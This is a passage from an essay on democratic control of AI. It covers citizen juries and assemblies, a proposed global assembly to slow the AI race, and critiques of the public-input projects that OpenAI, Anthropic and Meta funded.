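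Lotteries make it harder for a company to win allies in advance, because it cannot know who will be chosen, while it can support a friendly candidate years before an election. Secret ballots would help after the draw, since a company could not confirm that a member had voted as it hoped. They would weaken the personal accountability that Hennig values, but the assembly could still publish its joint reasons and the totals for each vote.

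### Small juries with limited powers

Samuel Bagg accepts that job offers are a danger but thinks the law could control them. A ban on later work in the same field would be unfair to career officials who had trained for it all their lives, and would waste their expertise. Someone who has studied a question for a weekend or a month loses far less, so Bagg would make the ban a condition of serving.

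AI makes that condition harder to define. Hospitals, schools and banks all use AI, so a ban on work involving it could shut members out of ordinary jobs. A programmer would probably refuse to serve, and the assembly would lose people who understand the subject. A narrower ban on payments from companies with a stake in the decision, including consultancy and speaking fees, would restrict members less. It would have to last for years, because a company could wait for a short ban to end and then reward them.

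Bagg would also give members less to decide. Bagg's paper on sortition and corruption proposes "citizen oversight juries", which would judge rival claims in a particular case against well-defined standards, much as trial juries do. Members would need little training, so facilitators would have fewer chances to manipulate them. The jury could also be small, because Bagg wants it to obstruct powerful interests, which doesn't require an accurate sample of the public.

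Such a jury might decide whether a regulator had good grounds to exempt a company's model from a legally required test. The regulator would defend the exemption, a consumer group would challenge it, and the jurors would uphold or cancel it. An official who hopes to work in the industry may be tempted to be lenient, while a juror under Bagg's ban would have less to gain from leniency.

But the jury could not decide whether the test was strict enough, and companies would have every reason to lobby the people who wrote it. Bagg would leave writing the test to elected legislators. Powerful interests influence them too, but he argues that parties set the political agenda at least somewhat openly and that elections give opponents a clear way to reverse a decision.

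*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* gives assemblies a wider role. They would review whether institutions had acted legitimately, which resembles Bagg's proposal, and also judge how much risk society should accept. The second task is as open-ended as the legislative work Bagg wants to keep from randomly chosen citizens. A reasonable compromise would make small juries' verdicts binding in individual cases and require governments to respond to an assembly's broader judgements, but not to obey them.

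### A global assembly to slow AI development

National bodies of either kind have limited reach, because developers and governments fear losing ground to foreign rivals. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for a slower pace. Other company heads agreed but stopped short of helping to work out the details, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

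Eleven days later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed as a remedy a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Their argument starts from two linked races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

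Landemore and Tang compare these races to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will. Many people instead assume that these races are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

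Made-up scores for one side show how the argument works:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Slowing down is better if the rival also slows down (4 to 3), but racing is better if the rival races (2 to 0). If *p* is the probability that the rival will slow down, slowing down is the better choice when 4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* exceeds two-thirds. A trusted witness who raised *p* from 50 to 80 per cent would therefore change the decision, even with no power to punish.

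More rivals make this harder. If a company has four competitors, each independently 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. That is just below the threshold, so even widespread good faith might not be enough. The argument also depends on giving racing alone a score of 3. If a company or country valued a lead at 5, racing would be its best choice whatever the rival did, and no witness could change that without penalties or rewards.

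Landemore and Tang think assurance requires both verification and a witness every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk limits would not reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government.

An assembly would help more with the second of these points than the first. Its members could set limits that no competitor had written and judge whether the evidence was good enough. They could not discover a hidden training run themselves, so their assurance would be only as reliable as the inspectors' access. Inspectors would need to enter both Chinese and American laboratories, and both governments would worry about what the inspectors might learn.

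Beijing would have particular reason to distrust the proposal, because one of its two authors is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and China claims Taiwan as its territory. Recruiters would need Beijing's permission to hold a lottery in China, and Washington might then doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. It might also dislike the assembly's composition. If seats followed population, an assembly of 100 would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States.

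Both governments also have an alternative they control, which is to talk to each other directly. After the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the countries would start talking about AI and "set up a protocol", according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. The Center for American Progress noted that on 8 September Bessent "poured cold water" on a related idea. Later that month, Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that the governments had agreed to hold talks and open a channel for AI incidents. Unlike an independent assembly, direct talks let each side protect its secrets and bargain over other matters.

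Public opinion might give the US government a reason to listen to an assembly. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites polling in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place. American politicians would find an assembly's considered verdict harder to dismiss than a poll, but they could easily dismiss it if most of the members were foreign. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so they would feel less of this pressure.

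The companies have the best reason to welcome an assembly, since their leaders say they want to slow down and cannot do so alone. They may still disagree about the terms. A leading company could accept a limit that left its rivals behind, while those rivals would want time to catch up first. Austin quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. A company that takes this view may value a shared slowdown less than Landemore and Tang assume.

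Under Landemore's three-tier plan for consulting the public, an assembly's principles could bind without a court, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, by damaging the reputation of those who flout them. Landemore acknowledges that many signatories of the Declaration violate it daily. Countries that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. Those penalties are a form of coercion, and governments and companies would have to impose them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises supporters of mini-publics for imagining that they can remove power relations from democracy, and the criticism applies here.

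Official backing would help, and Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly and governments to commit to acting on the results. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, wants to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, which could at least get citizens heard. But the UN answers to its member states, so an assembly that relied on it for money and authority would be less independent of governments. Under the three-tier plan, the heads of AI companies would also supply the platforms and resources for the first round, which would make the assembly's independence from those companies harder to prove.

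## Public input projects paid for by AI companies

By 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects to gather the public's views on how their AI systems should behave, according to Malkin and Alnemr's *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (2024). Many of these projects borrow representative samples, briefings and small-group discussions from citizens' assemblies. Critics object that the companies gain the legitimacy of these methods while still making every decision themselves. Hennig himself belonged to a team that OpenAI funded.

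### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. The call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchange opinions, deliberate and "ultimately decide on an outcome" by a transparent method. A footnote named sortition as one option. Each team had to build a prototype, try it with at least 500 people, release its code under an open licence, and publish a report by 20 October.

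OpenAI listed eight questions, such as when an AI assistant should give medical advice and whether it should offer emotional support. Teams could add their own, but the grants covered only model behaviour, which OpenAI explained it could test directly by comparing a modified model with the original. It said the answers mattered less than better methods for reaching them. It did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions, "at least for now", and described them as complements to government regulation, not substitutes.

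Nearly 1,000 teams applied to the program described in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The company reported two findings that limit how far the results can be relied on. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, which made them more enthusiastic about how models behave. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A company can therefore influence what the public appears to want by choosing when to ask and which round of answers to act on.

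Some of the methods worked well. The Collective Dialogues team used AI to draft policies from participants' statements, and *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports that 75 to 81 per cent of people supported the resulting guidelines. At a demonstration day in September, the team said it had done in two weeks what can take six months in peacekeeping. That weakens the objection that deliberation is too slow for AI. The team also warned that it might have found agreement so easily because it had picked an uncontroversial subject.

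### What Hennig's team built

Hennig's team, Deliberation at Scale, was based mostly in the Netherlands. It later renamed its project Common Ground, and an organisation called Dembrane continued the work. In each of its AI-facilitated video calls, three or four people discussed and agreed on principles for AI. The team thought the discussion essential because people may judge a proposal differently after talking about it than when they vote alone.

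The last of three tests had 449 participants. Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?* quotes a team member, CeesJan Mol, who reported that participants had expressed 6,835 opinions on 602 statements, most of which they had written themselves. The team was confident that people agreed on 226 of the statements. Each statement received about 11 opinions on average, so agreement on a typical statement came from only a few participants. Some participants also left in the middle of a discussion.

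David Moats and Chandrima Ganguly reviewed the whole programme and interviewed members of several teams, including Hennig's. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (2024), they report that Common Ground's AI facilitators could be clumsy but that most participants seemed to enjoy the calls and said they had learned from them. The team members interviewed warned against giving the public complete control, since people may know little about AI or how government works, and saw the method more as a way to start a conversation with local government.

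This view is far more cautious than Hennig's case for giving assemblies power, but the interviewees were anonymous, so it may not be his. OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI: Grant Recipient Demo Day* (2023) lists Hennig among the speakers, although a colleague, Jorim Theuns, presented the team's work. Hennig appears not to have commented publicly on OpenAI's funding. A process that leaves every decision to its sponsor falls well short of what he wants from sortition.

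### The legitimacy argument

Critics argue that a company chooses the question, pays for the process and decides what to do with the answer. They say it can then present the result as democratic, which may persuade politicians that the industry needs less regulation.

The claim about the question is well supported. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* points out that OpenAI's list left out the subjects the company was most criticised for, including transparency, its use of copyrighted training data and its consumption of resources. The political scientist Henry Farrell writes in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* that AI companies ask the public about questions they find a nuisance and avoid those central to their profits, such as who decides when to release a model and who gets the money. OpenAI acknowledged that the public could also decide economic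 questions, but a team that wrote its own question still had to ask about how models behave.

Democracy Technologies asks whether anyone would trust an oil company to fund a process on regulating oil. The teams OpenAI funded told Moats and Ganguly that it did not try to steer them after awarding the money. Its influence came earlier, through the terms of the funding call. OpenAI wanted large online exercises, so almost every team built a variation on Polis, a platform on which people vote on one another's statements. One team also said OpenAI preferred proposals in the form of principles, such as what an AI should or should not do. People who answer in that form have less opportunity to describe what worries them or to say that they do not want the technology at all.

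OpenAI announced that it has control over the results, so this is not in dispute. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, says the programme looks like "market research masquerading as a public good" and had no connection to decisions about releasing models. Moats and Ganguly report that Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX also used the phrase "market research" and argued that a process must be binding to be democratic.

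Harris's claim goes too far, because it would also disqualify Ireland's assemblies, which only advised. But Irish voters could remove politicians who ignored the advice, and they decided the constitutional questions themselves in referendums. The public has neither power when an assembly advises a company. An advisory assembly is therefore a weaker form of democracy when it advises a company than when it advises a government.

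Drawing on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, Farrell argues that a representative sample does not solve this problem, because a group that resembles the public can provide information about what the public thinks, but the resemblance gives it no authority to act for anyone. The public did not appoint OpenAI's participants, and they did not report back to it. Farrell has met many people in the field who sincerely believe in these projects, so he rejects the cynical view that the work is only window dressing, but the companies still make the decisions.

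The claim that these projects weaken regulation is the hardest to prove. OpenAI's timing looked bad. Greg Bensinger of Reuters noted that the company had recently threatened to leave the European Union over the proposed AI Act when it announced the grants. Democracy Technologies suspected "a new form of lobbying" that would use public input to suggest that technology companies can regulate themselves.

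Teddy Lee, a product manager at OpenAI, later gave the critics some support in a talk published as OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). He listed reasons for the company to share control over AI, most of which concerned public benefit, trust or sales in foreign markets. Another was that models which behaved as people wanted would be less likely to "force the legislators to take more severe action". This can be an honest reason, since a company that respects public wishes may leave legislators with less to correct. Still, it shows that OpenAI saw a link between public input and lighter regulation, despite calling the two complementary. But the EU passed the AI Act anyway, and none of these critics identifies a law that politicians abandoned because of a public input project.

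### What the companies changed

Anthropic went further than OpenAI's first experiments by training a model on public input. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on Collective Constitutional AI. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and an AI system uses it to judge a model's answers during training. About 1,000 Americans voted on principles for a chatbot and proposed their own. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a public constitution, trained a research model on it and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

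Anthropic reported that the two constitutions overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in tests and did equally well at language and mathematics. Anthropic did not put the whole public constitution into its products, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the project that told the model to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic alone decided to make this change to a deployed product.

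Meta's Community Forums used a more careful form of deliberation called Deliberative Polling, in which organisers survey a representative sample before and after the participants study and discuss an issue. Democracy Technologies noted that the first forum dealt with bullying and harassment. At the second, on AI chatbots, participants considered 38 policy proposals with arguments for and against each, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), which directed the process. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, and participants put questions from their small groups to experts.

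One question at the second forum was whether people should be allowed to use chatbots for romantic relationships. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that the forum had 166 small groups and a control group in each country. The control groups did not deliberate, so researchers could tell whether discussion had changed people's minds or opinion had shifted anyway.

Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who promotes democratic control of AI, praised Meta's process but wanted participants to have more power. Better deliberation does not give them that power, because a deliberative poll measures informed opinion and Meta can choose whether to act on it. Tracing a specific change in a Meta product to the forums is also much harder than tracing Claude's disability principle to Anthropic's project.

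In January 2024, after the grants, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. But many of the grant teams told Moats and Ganguly that the company had not seemed very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan.

The later work focused on the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In August 2025 the company published a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company adopted changes where they did not.

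Public input thus affected the rules for OpenAI's models, which the grants had not promised. But a survey does not meet OpenAI's 2023 definition of a democratic process, because respondents do not deliberate with one another or decide the outcome. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes collective alignment as a way to gather public feedback. As of late 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have given an outside public body a binding say over its models.

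### Transferring power by degrees

Advocates reply that early experiments have value even if their results are not binding, because public bodies can use the methods later. *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, which favours such methods, calls them a foundation and not a solution in themselves.

Hennig's former team, for example, had already worked with a municipal government during the grant programme, and later applied its method to subjects other than AI. IO+'s *Empowering every voice* reports that Dembrane and 12 other organisations won the European Commission's approval for a €3 million research project. OpenAI's money therefore helped develop tools that governments may use without the company's involvement. This answers the charge that the grants were useless to the public, but OpenAI may still have gained legitimacy from them.

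Another reply is that companies can give up power gradually. Few would let an untested assembly write binding rules for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so they need to see that a method works first. Ovadya was already developing "process cards" before the grants, and he introduced them to the programme with this in mind. The cards describe, in a standard format, what each method needs, what it produces and where it could fit into a company's decisions.

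He also helped to create the Democracy Levels framework, which *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) presents as a set of milestones towards meaningfully democratic AI. Its purpose is to guide organisations that want more legitimate decisions and to help outsiders evaluate them. The basic idea is that a decision becomes more democratic as authority moves from a single organisation to a democratic process. One of OpenAI's questions, when an assistant should give medical advice, can illustrate such a progression:

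1. OpenAI writes the rule without asking the public.
2. It consults an assembly, then writes the rule itself.
3. The assembly writes the rule, which takes effect unless OpenAI publishes its reasons for rejecting it.
4. The assembly's rule takes effect whether OpenAI likes it or not.
5. A permanent public body also decides which questions assemblies will consider, and OpenAI cannot abolish it.

The grants barely reached the second step. They tested ways to consult people, but OpenAI had not committed to using the answers. The 2025 survey reached that step, since OpenAI asked for opinions and then changed the Model Spec. The third step would be a much larger advance, because OpenAI would have to defend a refusal in public.

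A scale of this kind also gives critics a fair way to test the promise of gradual change. OpenAI moved from experiments to consultation in about two years, which is progress, but it has not said when or whether it will go further. If a company never moves beyond consultation, the claim that power is shifting gradually becomes less convincing. Ovadya's own approach carries this risk. An article excerpted in *Ovadya* (2023), a post on Equality by Lot, described him as telling AI companies that collective intelligence could set boundaries for AI while giving them "needed credibility". A company that gets this credibility from consultation alone has less reason to accept the boundaries.

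### What would answer the objection

A company could answer most of the objection by giving up control of the money, the agenda and the response. Control of the money is the easiest to give up. Governments could charge AI companies a levy and let a public body spend it, or a company could put money into an irrevocable trust.

Outside AI, Meta set up a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which has made binding rulings since January 2021 on whether particular posts may stay on Facebook and Instagram. The board's members are appointed experts, not citizens drawn by lot, and its advice on Meta's general policies is not binding. Still, the board shows that a technology company can accept outside decisions in individual cases, much as Samuel Bagg's oversight juries would require.

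Control of the agenda matters more, as the OpenAI grants showed. A small exercise by Moats and Ganguly illustrates what a company may miss when it writes the questions. They asked a group of teachers in Kolkata to try ChatGPT, expecting complaints that its quiz questions were too Western. The teachers did not mind that, but one worried that pupils would learn to predict the questions if teachers across the country used the same tool. The group was informal and came from the researchers' own contacts, so little can be concluded about Indian teachers in general, but this problem would probably never have come up in response to a list of questions about model behaviour.

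An assembly should therefore be able to add subjects to its remit, including whether a company should release a model at all. Landemore and Tang demand that a global assembly be independent of AI companies, which would require at least this power. Some limits would still be reasonable, such as a rule that members could not order a company to break the law or publish details that would help someone build a weapon.

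A prior commitment to act is the most important condition, because without it a company can still ignore an independent assembly. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes OpenAI as a "committed audience" for the consultation on AI risks that the Collective Intelligence Project ran in June 2023. That role committed OpenAI only to listen. One recommendation in the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* was to "create and empower" forums for public input, but companies have yet to empower them.

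A company making a real commitment would specify the decision, the majority required and the deadline for complying. For example, OpenAI could promise to adopt within six months any lawful rule on medical advice that two-thirds of an assembly supported. An independent panel would have to judge claims that the rule was unsafe or technically impossible, because OpenAI could otherwise use those exceptions to avoid complying.

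Someone must also enforce the promise after the members have gone home. A contract with an independent organisation would let that organisation sue, and a law could make compliance a condition of selling the model. Organised groups with a lasting interest could also keep watch. In a Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Farrell and Hahrie Han describe a dispute over the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated it at first, but patients and donors' families won a place and stayed until the two sides reached a compromise, which took a decade. That is too slow for most rules about AI models, but patients' groups and trade unions could notice much sooner that a company had missed its deadline.
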